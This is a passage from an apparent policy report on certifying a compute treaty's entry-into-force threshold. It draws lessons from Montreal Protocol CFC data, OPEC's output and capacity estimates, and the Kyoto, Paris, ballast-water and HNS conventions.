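The accountants did not try to verify the questionnaires. The companies' own error estimates implied that their cumulative totals were accurate to within about 1 per cent, but several producing countries did not take part. The Soviet Union had published figures showing growth of 18 per cent a year from 1968 to 1975, but none for later years. The survey assumed that this growth had continued, set Eastern Europe's output at 15 per cent of the Soviet figure and set China's at zero. The assumed Soviet and Eastern European output made up about a sixth of the world total for 1981.

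At that growth rate, Soviet output of the two chemicals would have reached about 238,000 tonnes in 1986. The Soviet government later reported consuming 122,000 tonnes of all CFCs in 1990. The extrapolation was probably too high by a factor of about two, although output in 1986 and consumption in 1990 are not strictly comparable. The survey soon dropped the extrapolation. By 1986 its tables had no Soviet estimates for any year after 1975, according to UNEP's *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity, Use, Emissions, Trade*. UNEP thought the 21 companies then taking part probably supplied over 80 per cent of the world's data on CFC-11 and CFC-12.

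The survey also divided sales only between the northern and southern hemispheres, so UNEP had to get figures for each country's share from governments.

### Countries that did not answer

Governments had shown little interest in providing data before the protocol existed. When UNEP asked more than 170 of them for data ahead of a 1986 workshop, it received 18 replies. But by the end of 1988, 70 countries and the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, had reported data, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989).

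For governments that had not replied, UNEP estimated the figures from whatever data it had. In May and June 1988 it sent each government the estimate for its country and said it would treat the number as correct unless the government objected by 30 August, and none objected.

The Nairobi experts had also agreed that UNEP would treat any government's figure as accurate. This rule was practical when one expert was complaining that the unofficial estimates for his own country contradicted one another. It would be dangerous for compute, because governments outside the treaty could delay its entry into force by inflating their figures.

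The world total for 1986 kept changing as reports came in. The October 1988 figure below is from UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1988), and the May 1990 figure from its *Revised Report on Data on Production, Imports, Exports and Consumption* (1990).

| Date of estimate | World consumption in 1986 (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| October 1988 | 1,149,000 |
| End of 1988, used for entry into force | 1,140,000 |
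| May 1990 | 1,173,998 |
| May 1991 | 1,171,976 |

The total rose by 3 per cent after 1988 because governments replaced some of UNEP's estimates with their own figures. In May 1990, UNEP was still using its own estimates for 21 countries outside the protocol, including China. These estimates and a few for members made up about 6 per cent of the world total. Reported production was 36,000 tonnes below estimated consumption, and UNEP attributed the gap to producers that had not reported.

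### Who found that the condition was met

The depositary was the Secretary-General of the United Nations, but UNEP's secretariat did the calculation. In October 1988 a group of lawyers in The Hague discussed a draft letter from UNEP's head informing the Secretary-General that the ratifiers had passed the two-thirds threshold "as assessed by the UNEP Secretariat", using data from states. The draft included no request for him to check the calculation.

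By the end of December, 29 states and the EEC had ratified, and UNEP put their share at 83 per cent. The table reconstructs how that share grew, using the ratification dates and the national figures that UNEP published in 1991. It counts EEC members only once the EEC itself had ratified.

| Date in 1988 | Main ratifiers by then | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | United States, Canada, Mexico and four others | 32% |
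| 29 September | Japan | 43% |
| 10 November | Soviet Union | 54% |
| 16 December | EEC | 81% |
| 30 December | Finland, Switzerland | 82% |

The ratifiers' share went from well below the threshold to well above it in a single day, so errors of a few percentage points did not matter. UNEP's 1988 draft *Harmonization of Data on Production, Imports and Exports of Substances* had put the first seven ratifiers at about 38 per cent, six points higher than the later data imply. For the final count to be wrong about the threshold being met, non-ratifiers would have had to consume about 2.4 times as much as UNEP estimated.

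With a different set of ratifiers, the same data could have been too inaccurate to show whether the two-thirds threshold had been met. Suppose the United States, the EEC and Japan had ratified, along with enough states that used almost no CFCs to bring the number of ratifications to eleven. On the 1991 figures, the United States, the EEC and Japan consumed 780,304 tonnes in 1986. That is 68.4 per cent of the world total that UNEP used in 1988, but 66.6 per cent of the 1991 total, about 1,000 tonnes short of two-thirds. The protocol would have taken effect based on an estimate that later reports contradicted, and Article 16 did not provide for a recount. Estimates of compute have changed by more than that. When Epoch AI corrected its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, it removed the equivalent of nearly 4 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025.

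Without a fixed reference year, states could also have argued about which year's consumption figures applied. Developing countries that had joined the protocol accounted for less than 10 per cent of total consumption in 1986 but nearly 20 per cent in 1991, according to a later UNEP report.

### Reporting a baseline

Once the protocol was in force, the 1986 figures also determined each industrialised country's limit, which was a percentage of its own 1986 level. A state that overstated its baseline by 10 per cent could therefore consume 10 per cent more at every stage until the final phase-out. UNEP's *Article 7* gives each new party three months to report its 1986 production, imports and exports, or "the best possible estimates of such data" if it has no actual data.

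Many parties missed the reporting deadline. In May 1990 the protocol had 57 parties, counting the EEC. Of these, 21 had reported complete data, 16 had reported incomplete data, and four had said they had no data. Another four had said that someone else's report covered them, and two still had time to report. The remaining ten had sent nothing, but a joint report covered five of them, including Britain and Italy. By April 1991 UNEP had sent six rounds of requests for data.

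The Soviet Union, which accounted for almost 11 per cent of world consumption, reported late and supplied figures for 1990. UNEP entered them as 1986 data while it asked for clarification. The protocol's Implementation Committee later had some success by asking countries that repeatedly failed to report to explain themselves in person. It invited 16. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought data or sent some shortly before the meeting.

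Customs codes caused a problem that a compute treaty would also face. The Harmonized System put the pure chemicals under one heading and mixtures under another, and both headings included many other substances. One party said this made it impossible to report each chemical separately. Experts from several governments proposed new six-digit codes in 1988, but customs services did not begin using separate codes for the main CFCs until 1996. Drafters who want a customs code for AI chips should probably ask for it years before they need it.

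Secrecy hindered baseline reporting more than it hindered the entry-into-force count. The count needed only one total per country, and UNEP did not regard each country's percentage as confidential. Several governments objected to reporting chemical by chemical, because the figures could expose a company's business in a country with one or two producers. Experts considered giving the job to a private accounting firm, relying on national audit certificates, or letting states report only totals if they accepted outside audits. The parties decided in 1989 that each state must report every substance separately, with a provision for data it considered confidential, according to the United Nations (1989). A year later they decided that national consumption figures would not be confidential.

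### Correcting a baseline

UNEP (2001) distinguishes the base year, the first year for which parties must report a substance, from the baseline, the level against which their limits are set. For some chemicals and countries, the baseline is not a single year's figure. Developing countries' baselines are usually averages over several years after the base year, so a mistake in the data for any of those years affects the limit.

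Decisions in 2001 and 2003 set out how to correct a baseline. A state must identify the years with wrong figures, propose new ones and explain how it collected and checked the data. It must also supply evidence such as invoices, customs documents or surveys. The Implementation Committee reviews the request before the parties decide.

Lebanon used this route in 2004 for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to fumigate soil. The parties let it raise its baseline from 152.4 to 236.4 tonnes, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. Developing countries had to cut their use to 80 per cent of the baseline by 2005, so Lebanon's limit for that year rose from 122 to 189 tonnes. A correction like this affects only one state's limit, but a correction of the same size to a large state's compute stock could mean that a compute treaty should never have entered into force. The drafters would therefore need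 to say whether the original finding stands after such a correction.

### Undeclared CFC-11 in the air

Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, and the protocol banned nearly all of it worldwide from 2010. Scientists could check this without asking anyone. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years, long enough for winds to spread it around the globe, so a few remote stations can track the world total. About 2 per cent breaks down each year, which leaves a simple calculation:

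emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount that breaks down

If the air holds 5 million tonnes, about 100,000 tonnes break down in a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, emissions must have added about 60,000. Old foam and refrigerators keep leaking some after production stops, but these emissions should decline gradually.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen instead. The fall in CFC-11 concentrations had slowed by about half after 2012. Using a simple model, they estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25 per cent. More detailed models suggested that changes in the atmosphere might account for up to half of that increase. But the difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source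 in the north, and at Mauna Loa in Hawaii CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants.

A year later, also in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and modelled the winds to work out where the gas had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000, and the increase came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. It explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They found no significant increase in other regions with suitable data, but much of the world had no station close enough to detect one.

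The treaty's technology panel investigated the emissions (TEAP 2019), and China stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 level. The method had worked, but the first paper appeared about six years after emissions began to rise. Air measurements also detect only the CFC-11 that escapes, and foam traps much of it for decades, so the illegal producers had probably made considerably more than the measurements showed.

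*F Gases at the Fenceline* (2023), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, lists rising emissions of several other CFCs and related chemicals whose sources remain uncertain. It links most of them to chemical production, including use as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals). The experts of 1988 had recommended leaving feedstock out of the production figures. A compute treaty that exempted small clusters or gaming cards would leave a similar gap in its figures, and air sampling could not show how large that gap had become.

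### Counting chips from the supply side

Ten parties, counting the EEC as one, made 99 per cent of the CFCs and halons that governments reported for 1986. Taiwan's share of AI chip packaging makes that industry even more concentrated, so a certifier could estimate the world total of AI compute from production too.

An accounting firm could also run a version of the industry survey. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the other chip designers would report how many chips of each model they had delivered to each country, and the firm would publish only the national totals. The accountants would need the right to inspect sales ledgers, which those running the CFC survey never had. They would also find it harder to hide individual companies' figures, because the CFC survey combined about 20 producers, while nearly all the AI chips in many countries may come from Nvidia.

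Huawei might refuse to take part, as the Soviet Union in effect did. The certifier would then have to estimate Huawei's output, and the Soviet case suggests that extrapolating from a few years of fast growth is risky. China had about 10 per cent of world AI compute by Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, close to the Soviet share of CFC consumption in 1986. If the certifier doubled its estimate for a country with that share, the combined share of all other countries would fall from 90 per cent to about 82.

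Atmospheric measurements eventually exposed undeclared CFC factories, but chips release nothing that builds up worldwide in proportion to their number. If a state secretly made and packaged its own chips, they would appear in neither Taiwan's records nor the accountants' survey, and the certifier would have to find the factory or the data centres.

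## How OPEC came to rely on outside estimates of oil output

Unlike UNEP, which accepted any CFC figure a government gave it, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) checks its members' oil output by averaging outside analysts' estimates. It uses these averages to judge whether members keep to their quotas, the ceilings it sets on most members' crude oil production. OPEC and its allies, including Russia, form OPEC+, which pumps about half the world's oil, according to The New Arab's *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks*. In 2026 OPEC+ also had consultants estimate how much its members could produce, which is closer to measuring a country's stock of chips.

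### Why members misreport

Quotas keep the oil price up, but each member earns more if it quietly exceeds its own. Suppose oil is at about $70 a barrel and a member with a quota of 4 million barrels a day sells an extra 200,000, or 0.2 per cent of world demand. If the extra oil lowers the price by 2 per cent, the member still earns about $8 million a day more, while the other OPEC members, which produce some 24 million barrels a day between them, lose about $34 million. The member would therefore like to sell 4.2 million barrels and report 4 million. OPEC+ also tells members that overproduce to make deeper cuts later, which gives them another reason to hide the excess.

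OPEC introduced quotas in 1982. In the mid-1980s it hired a Dutch accounting firm to audit its members, but some members would not cooperate fully. OPEC came to rely instead on trade publications, consultancies and energy agencies, which it calls secondary sources. They estimate output from tanker movements, refinery purchases and conversations with traders. Argus, a commodity price reporting company and one of these sources, describes OPEC's output figures as an average of secondary sources in *Opec sticks to oil demand forecasts* (2026).

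OPEC still publishes members' own figures in a separate table. The comparison below, in thousands of barrels a day, comes from the monthly report that OPEC (2026) issued in March.

| Member and period | Average of outside sources | Member's own figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, December 2025 | 917 | 1,120 | +22% |
| Venezuela, February 2026 | 903 | 1,021 | +13% |
| Nigeria, February 2026 | 1,460 | 1,314 | −10% |
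| Iraq, average for 2024 | 4,163 | 3,862 | −7% |
| Iraq, February 2026 | 4,188 | 4,140 | −1% |
| Saudi Arabia, February 2026 | 10,110 | 10,111 | 0% |

Iraq met its 2024 target of about 4 million barrels a day by its own count, but not by the outside count. Venezuela was exempt from cuts, according to the International Energy Agency's *Oil Market Report* (2026), so it could report a high figure without breaching a quota. Iran and Gabon gave OPEC no figures, but OPEC had outside estimates for both.

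The Saudi figures match almost exactly, but the 10,111 is what Saudi Arabia supplied to the market. A footnote gives the country's production in February as 10,882, some 8 per cent more. Johnston (2026), in *OPEC+ Data Deck (November 2026)*, found Saudi Arabia's declared production still notably above its market supply in October. A compute treaty could have the same problem with chips that a state has bought but not installed. Better estimates would not settle whether to count them.

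### Who chooses the analysts

OPEC+ ministers, advised by OPEC's secretariat, choose the secondary sources that estimate their own countries' output. In March 2022 they dropped the International Energy Agency (IEA), which represents mostly rich, oil-importing countries, and added the consultancies Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy. Press reports quoted people in OPEC+ who doubted that the IEA was independent of the United States and who complained about a large revision to its figures for past oil demand.

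In February 2025 a ministerial committee replaced Rystad and the US Energy Information Administration with the commercial firms Kpler, OilX and ESAI. OPEC said only that its secretariat had done a thorough analysis. A source in the group told Reuters that the American agency had not been supplying the data OPEC needed and that the decision was not political. The timing still looked suspicious, because President Trump had publicly urged OPEC to lower oil prices less than two weeks earlier.

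Neither change shows that ministers wanted lower output figures, but whoever chooses the sources can influence the result. Replacing one of seven sources with another whose estimate for Iraq is 350,000 barrels a day lower reduces Iraq's average by 50,000 barrels a day, even if Iraq is pumping as much as before. A compute treaty could reduce this risk by naming its analysts, and setting a procedure for replacing them, before anyone knows which states will ratify.

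### Measuring what a country could produce

OPEC+ usually sets a member's quota by subtracting a cut from a baseline, so a higher baseline lets the member produce more. With a cut of 10 per cent, a member with a baseline of 4.9 million barrels a day may produce 4.41 million, and one with a baseline of 6 million may produce 5.4 million. At $70 a barrel, the difference is worth about $25 billion a year.

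Members had argued over baselines for years. The United Arab Emirates and Iraq had expanded their capacity and wanted higher quotas, while some African members' capacity had shrunk. Angola left OPEC in 2024 after it received a lower target than it had asked for. In May 2025 ministers told the secretariat to design an assessment of every member's capacity, and on 30 November they approved the design. MEES (2025), an oil industry newsletter, called the agreement historic.

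Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) reports that the consultants were to estimate each country's maximum sustainable capacity, meaning the highest crude output it can reach within 90 days and then sustain for a full year, allowing for planned maintenance. They would work from January to September 2026, and their estimates would set the baselines for 2027. Members could then have their capacity reassessed every year, starting each March.

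Not every member could use the same assessor.

| Countries | Who assesses capacity |
|---|---|
| Most of OPEC+ | An American consultancy, DeGolyer and MacNaughton |
| Russia and Venezuela | A firm from outside the United States |
| Iran | No firm; average output from August to October 2026, as estimated by OPEC's secondary sources |

The split is due to sanctions. According to the website of DeGolyer and MacNaughton, the American consultancy, the arrangement for Iran uses domestic figures. If OPEC instead applied the rule that Argus reported, it averaged Iran's output over months affected by an American blockade. Johnston found that the blockade had cut production in October 2026 to its lowest since the 1980s. Such an average would reflect the blockade more than what Iranian wells can produce.

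A compute treaty might need a similar split, with one assessor for American data centres and another for Chinese ones. Both would have to apply the same definition, and a certifier could test this by asking them to assess the same third country. If one assessor's estimates were 10 per cent higher than the other's, a state it assessed with a tenth of world compute would gain nearly one percentage point in its measured share.

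Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, defended the mechanism as "fair and transparent", according to IENE's *New OPEC+ Production Mechanism Will Help Stabilise Markets, Saudi Energy Minister Says* (2025). He also said it rewarded members who invest, because the consultants would consider planned drilling and new projects. That makes sense if the aim is to encourage investment, but it means part of each estimate depends on plans the member itself supplies. The equivalent for compute would be counting chips a state has ordered. A treaty would do better to count only chips that exist on the reference date.

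### Iraq's objection

Iraq backed the assessment at first. In June 2026 its oil ministry said that members would settle any demands over capacity through OPEC+'s technical and consensus-based procedures, according to Xinhua's *Iraq denies plans to leave OPEC, emphasizes production quota reevaluation* (2026). That same month, ministers affirmed the importance of finishing the assessment.

By then a war involving Iran had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and the consultants were trying to estimate how much oil Gulf states could produce while they could not export much of it. Iraq's exports had fallen from 99.8 million barrels in February to 9.9 million in April. The United Arab Emirates, one of the members with the most to gain from a new baseline, left OPEC+ in May.

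The consultants' preliminary figure for Iraq was 4.9 million barrels a day (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, 2026). Iraq rejected it as too low, and Kazakhstan also disputed its own result. Iraq wanted OPEC+ to recognise about 6 million (EconoTimes, *Iraq Seeks Recognition of About Six Million Barrels a Day*, 2026).

The outside evidence supports the consultants. The IEA estimates Iraq's capacity at 4.87 million barrels a day, according to Scott (2026), in *900,000 Bpd Data Gap Undermines Iraq's Push For A Bigger OPEC+ Production*. Baghdad claimed that it was already producing more than 5 million, but the IEA put its September output at 4.1 million. OPEC's secondary sources put output at about 4.0 million in September and 4.49 million in October, according to EconoTimes' *OPEC Crude Output Climbed to 27.16 Million Bpd in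 October* (2026). However, these output figures don't prove that Iraq could not produce more in peacetime.

The claim was also awkward for Iraq, because producing more than 5 million barrels a day would put it at least 569,000 over its target of 4.431 million. Baghdad replied that its exports were within the limit, but OPEC+ counts production. In 2024, when a low figure helped Iraq show compliance, its own figure had been 7 per cent below the outside average. By 2026 the rule meant that a high figure could win Iraq a larger quota, and its claim was more than 20 per cent above the outside estimates.

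OPEC's secretary-general, Haitham Al Ghais, said in mid-November that an "independent and objective process" had established the capacities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*. On 29 November the ministers endorsed the assessments as a reference for 2027 baselines but did not use them to set quotas, and they let some countries hold further talks with the consultants until the end of March, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* reports. They are due to decide on output levels on 6 June 2027, or earlier if the market allows. Delegates told Reuters that current targets would continue through the first quarter. Iraq, which was asking for a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, denied on 1 December that it might leave OPEC, according to EconoTimes' *Iraq Rules Out OPEC Exit While Seeking 5.9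 Million-Barrel-a-Day Quota* (2026).

Iraq had accepted the assessor and the method but still rejected the figure. OPEC+ works by consensus and had no rule making the consultants' figure final, so one determined member could delay the result. OPEC+ could tolerate the delay because the old quotas stayed in place. A compute treaty would have no earlier limits to rely on before its entry into force, and a state could block the treaty just by disputing its own figure. The drafters would need a deadline for objections and a rule that the assessor's figure stands if the parties have not agreed on another by then.

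Disputes of this size could matter because they change a country's share of the total. The IEA puts the capacity of all OPEC+ countries at about 48 million barrels a day. Iraq's share of that is 10 per cent using the consultants' figure and 12 per cent using its own. China holds about a tenth of world compute, so a similar disagreement over its chips would move its share by about two percentage points.

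### How far oil resembles compute

Oil output is a flow, while compute and production capacity are stocks that a country can leave unused, so the 2026 assessment is a closer parallel than the secondary sources. But capacity is partly a forecast. Iraq could prove that it can produce 6 million barrels a day only by sustaining that output for a long time, which would break its quota and was hardly possible during the war. A state that claims an extra million chips can show them to an inspector, so disagreements about compute should be easier to settle than disagreements about oil capacity, provided the state admits inspectors.

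Oil is much easier to observe from outside than chips are, because it leaves by tanker every month and each cargo has a buyer who keeps their own records. Johnston compares official production figures with output estimated from visible shipments. Even so, tankers in the Gulf of Oman have been transferring oil to one another without identifying themselves, and he warns that some shipments are discovered only later. A chip may cross a border once and then stay in the same building for years, so analysts who miss that delivery will not see another the next month that reveals the mistake.

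Oil analysts also compete for customers who trade on their figures, so they can lose business if they make large errors. A treaty body would find only a handful of compute analysts for a panel, and these analysts borrow figures from one another, so averaging their estimates would count some evidence twice.

### Combining several estimates

Suppose states that have ratified a treaty hold exactly 3.2 million H100e and all other states hold 2 million. The ratifiers have 62 per cent of the total, enough to meet a 60 per cent threshold. Five analysts estimate the other states' compute, and some make an error that adds 2 million H100e to their figure.

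| Analysts with the error | Estimates | Average | Median | Average without highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Two | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 4.1, 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Three | 1.8, 1.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

If the treaty used a plain average, as OPEC does, a single biased analyst would lower the ratifiers' share to 57 per cent and keep the treaty from taking effect. The median would not move until three of the five estimates were wrong. Dropping the highest and lowest estimates would protect against one bad estimate, but not against two that err in the same direction.

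No method in the table copes with an error that most of the analysts share. The median then does worst of all, and a certifier who threw out the figures furthest from the rest would discard the two good ones. For the average, a standard formula gives the loss. If n equally accurate analysts have errors with a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent analysts. Five analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones.

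A better remedy is to find out where the estimates come from before combining them. If the three analysts in the last row all took their figure for Huawei from the same firm, the certifier could merge their estimates into a single one of 4.1 million. The median of 1.8, 1.9 and 4.1 million is 1.9 million, which puts the ratifiers at 63 per cent, close to the true figure. The treaty would have to require analysts to disclose their sources, and some would refuse because they sell their data.

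Medians, however, may not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose three analysts divide world compute among countries A, B and C as 70, 10 and 20 per cent; 60, 30 and 10; and 50, 25 and 25. The medians are 60, 25 and 20, which add up to 105 per cent. The certifier can avoid this by having each analyst calculate the ratifiers' share from a complete set of figures, then taking the median of those shares. This requires analysts who cover the whole world. ChinaTalk's estimates, for example, cover only China, so the certifier could use them only to replace the Chinese figure in someone else's count.

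## How treaty bodies have certified that a threshold was met

Iraq can keep disputing its oil capacity because OPEC+ has no rule that makes any figure final. A treaty that takes effect once a numerical threshold is met needs such a rule, since the depositary must eventually tell states whether they are bound. Drafters have settled the figures by attaching a table to the treaty, relying on a commercial database, or requiring each ratifying state to submit its own data.

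### Tables agreed in advance

For the Kyoto Protocol to enter into force, at least 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, according to a British minister's summary in Hansard (*HC Deb 16 December 1998 vol 322 c541W*, 1998). The conference that adopted the protocol in December 1997 put the 1990 figures in a table, which the UNFCCC secretariat compiled from reports that 34 countries had submitted by 11 December, the last day of the conference. The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent of the total of 13.7 billion tonnes, and Russia for 17.4 per cent.

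After that, certifying the share meant adding up percentages. The depositary, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, did not have to measure emissions. A country's weight in the count stayed the same even if it later revised its 1990 inventory.

The protocol covers six gases, according to LegaCarta's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, but the table covers only carbon dioxide. It also leaves out forests and land use because countries had reported those in different ways. Drafters of a compute threshold could likewise count only the dozen most common chip models, even if the treaty restricted many more.

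Some industrialised countries are missing from the table because they had not reported in time. Ukraine is one, so its ratification in 2004 raised the number of ratifying countries without changing their share of emissions. If the table had listed 700 million tonnes for Ukraine, for example, the ratifiers' share just before Russia joined would have been 47 per cent instead of 44, still too low to meet the threshold.

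Fixed weights also let every government work out who could block the protocol. The United States rejected it in 2001 and Australia followed, which left at most 62 per cent of the total weight. Russia, Japan or Germany could then have kept the total below 55 per cent by not ratifying. Japan and Germany ratified in 2002, but Russia did not ratify until November 2004. In May of that year, the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. The protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

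The Paris Agreement required 55 parties with an estimated 55 per cent of global emissions, so its table had to include countries with much weaker statistics. UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21* gives the latest figure each country had reported by 12 December 2015, whatever year it covered. The years run from 1990 for Tanzania to 2013 for most industrialised countries. Brunei, Equatorial Guinea, Libya, Somalia and South Sudan have no figure.

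| Country | Year of data | Emissions (Gg, or thousand tonnes) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2005 | 7,465,862 | 20.09% |
| United States | 2013 | 6,649,700 | 17.89% |
| India | 2000 | 1,523,767 | 4.10% |
| Sierra Leone | 2000 | 365,107 | 0.98% |
| Spain | 2013 | 322,003 | 0.87% |
| Niue | 1994 | 4,422 | 0.01% |
| Nauru | 2000 | 19 | 0.00% |

The UNFCCC's table wrongly lists Sierra Leone as emitting more than Spain. Its figure for Niue, a Pacific island with about 2,000 people, works out to over 2,000 tonnes per person, roughly a hundred times the American level. Somebody may have entered tonnes as thousands of tonnes. The UNFCCC noted under the table that the total "does not represent an accurate estimate" of global emissions and was only for working out when the agreement would take effect.

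Errors like these hardly affect the result. Deleting Sierra Leone's entry would raise a coalition with 54.5 per cent to 55.0, so it would matter only in a very close count. China's old figure could have affected the result more. If China's emissions had reached 12 billion tonnes by 2013, a coalition without China that had 55 per cent in the table would have had only 49 per cent of the corrected total. But China did join, together with the United States, in September 2016, and the two had 38 per cent between them. Ratifiers passed the threshold on 5 October, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than a year after its adoption.

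Mixed dates would distort a compute table far more than an emissions table, because compute stocks grow much faster. If China had 10 per cent of world compute but its entry was two years older than everyone else's, the table would show less than 2 per cent. Drafters could copy one note in the Paris table almost word for word. It gives the European Union's emissions as 12.08 per cent of the total and specifies that they do not count in addition to those of the member states.

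Agreements on traded commodities used similar tables decades earlier. The United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999) describes the cocoa agreement of 1980. To enter into force, that agreement needed at least five exporting countries with 80 per cent of the exports listed in one annex, and importing countries with 70 per cent of the imports listed in another. A compute treaty could similarly set one threshold for states that make chips and another for states that host them.

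Under the 1981 tin agreement, if ratifiers did not meet the required percentages by a set date, the Secretary-General would invite them to a meeting where they could decide to put the agreement into force among themselves, in whole or in part.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only when all 44 states on an unweighted list have ratified it. Its drafters listed the states that had participated in that year's negotiations in Geneva and that appeared in two publications of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one on power reactors and one on research reactors. This rule requires no measurement, but it gives every listed state a veto. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China and India, and the treaty has never entered into force.

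### A commercial database: the ballast water convention

Ships take on water for stability and pump it out at their destination, along with any organisms in it. The Ballast Water Management Convention of 2004 requires ships to manage or treat this water. The convention was to enter into force 12 months after at least 30 states, together holding 35 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, had joined. It does not specify a source or reference date for the tonnage figures.

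The depositary is the head of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, which gets its tonnage figures from the company IHS Maritime & Trade. A ship counts toward the tonnage of the state whose flag it flies, regardless of who owns it. The count therefore relies on a clear rule for assigning ships to states and an established register for each fleet, neither of which exists for AI chips.

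Some 44 states with about 32.8 per cent of world tonnage had joined before Indonesia joined on 24 November 2015, according to Seatrade Maritime News. Morocco and Ghana also ratified that month. An IMO spokesperson said checks on the exact size of Indonesia's fleet were under way and the result would come that week.

It took until the new year. IMO's *Entry into force still unconfirmed* (2015) explains that the company normally supplies figures twice a year, in December for treaties and in June for calculating states' membership fees. States have until the end of October to confirm their tonnage, and the deadline for setting fees is so tight that some of the June figures go out unverified. On 16 December the IMO released that year's fee figures to its members, which suggested that the ratifiers had passed 35 per cent by a very small margin. Industry sources told Seatrade Maritime News (2015)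 that the difference was as little as 0.02 or 0.03 per cent.

The IMO's Secretary-General, Koji Sekimizu, knew that some parties had gained tonnage since June and others had lost it, so he asked for a complete verification as of the dates of the three November ratifications rather than announce entry into force on those figures. Meanwhile, shipowners did not know whether their year to prepare had already begun. If the threshold had been reached, the convention would have taken effect on 24 November 2016, a year after Indonesia's ratification, regardless of when the check ended.

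In January 2016, IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* reported that the ratifiers had at most 34.56 per cent of tonnage. ECO Magazine's *IMO* gives the final figure as 34.35 per cent. That figure was for fleets on 31 December, although Sekimizu had asked about November. TradeWinds reports that manufacturers and shipowners had expected a different answer because they thought a reassessment of Indonesia's fleet might put the total over the threshold. Maritime Cyprus' *Ballast Water Convention to enter into force in 2017* (2016), a post on a shipping blog, says the fleet turned out to be smaller than documented.

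If the industry sources were right about the margin, the unverified share was too high by almost 0.7 percentage points, or about 2 per cent of the ratifiers' tonnage. This error is small compared with those in compute estimates. A 0.7-point error in the 20 million H100e that companies had sold by the end of 2025 would be 140,000 H100e, about as much compute as the servers in the Supermicro smuggling case provided.

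The IMO did not correct the fee figures after the verification, so it had two official tonnages for the same states, one for fees and one for the treaty. Keeping separate counts is sensible because states that pay fees by tonnage have a reason to report small fleets, and a correction to one count need not reopen the other.

Finland joined on 8 September 2016, bringing the total to 35.1441 per cent, with 52 parties. The IMO announced this the same day (IMO, 2016), and the convention entered into force a year later. The margin was again thin, at 0.14 percentage points, or 1.7 million gross tons in a world fleet of roughly 1.2 billion. That is equivalent to about nine of the largest container ships. However, the company had checked its whole database only months before.

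If Sekimizu had relied on the unverified figures, the convention would have bound states more than nine months too early, and shipowners would have bought equipment sooner than the law required.

### Figures that ratifying states hand in

A convention on hazardous and noxious substances (HNS) will compensate victims when ships spill chemicals or other dangerous cargo. Its first version, from 1996, never took effect. Few states ratified it, partly because companies found packaged goods hard to track. Most of the states that did ratify it failed to send the required cargo reports, so the depositary could not certify the quantity of cargo.

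A 2010 protocol exempted packaged goods from the levy that pays for compensation, and it required each state to submit its cargo figures with its instrument of ratification. The IMO's Secretary-General must not accept an instrument without them. The state must then report every year until the treaty enters into force. If it misses a report, it stops counting as a contracting state until it submits it.

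IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026) quotes the conditions. At least twelve states had to join, including four with 2 million gross tons of shipping each, and their importers had to have received at least 40 million tonnes of the relevant cargo in the previous calendar year. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified in April 2026 and brought the number of states to twelve. The treaty still had to wait for the remaining cargo reports for 2025, and the last condition was met on 29 May, according to IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026). (The IOPC Funds, which compensate victims of oil spills, are helping to set up the new scheme.)

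| State | Cargo counted towards the threshold, 2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | 11,470,207 |
| Belgium | 9,703,718 |
| Türkiye | 7,632,838 |
| South Africa | 4,739,724 |
| France | 3,828,298 |
| Sweden | 3,645,810 |
| Germany | 3,023,510 |
| Canada | 2,203,227 |
| Norway | 1,896,108 |
| Denmark | 949,272 |
| Estonia | 391,405 |
| Slovakia | 0 |
| Total | 49,484,117 |

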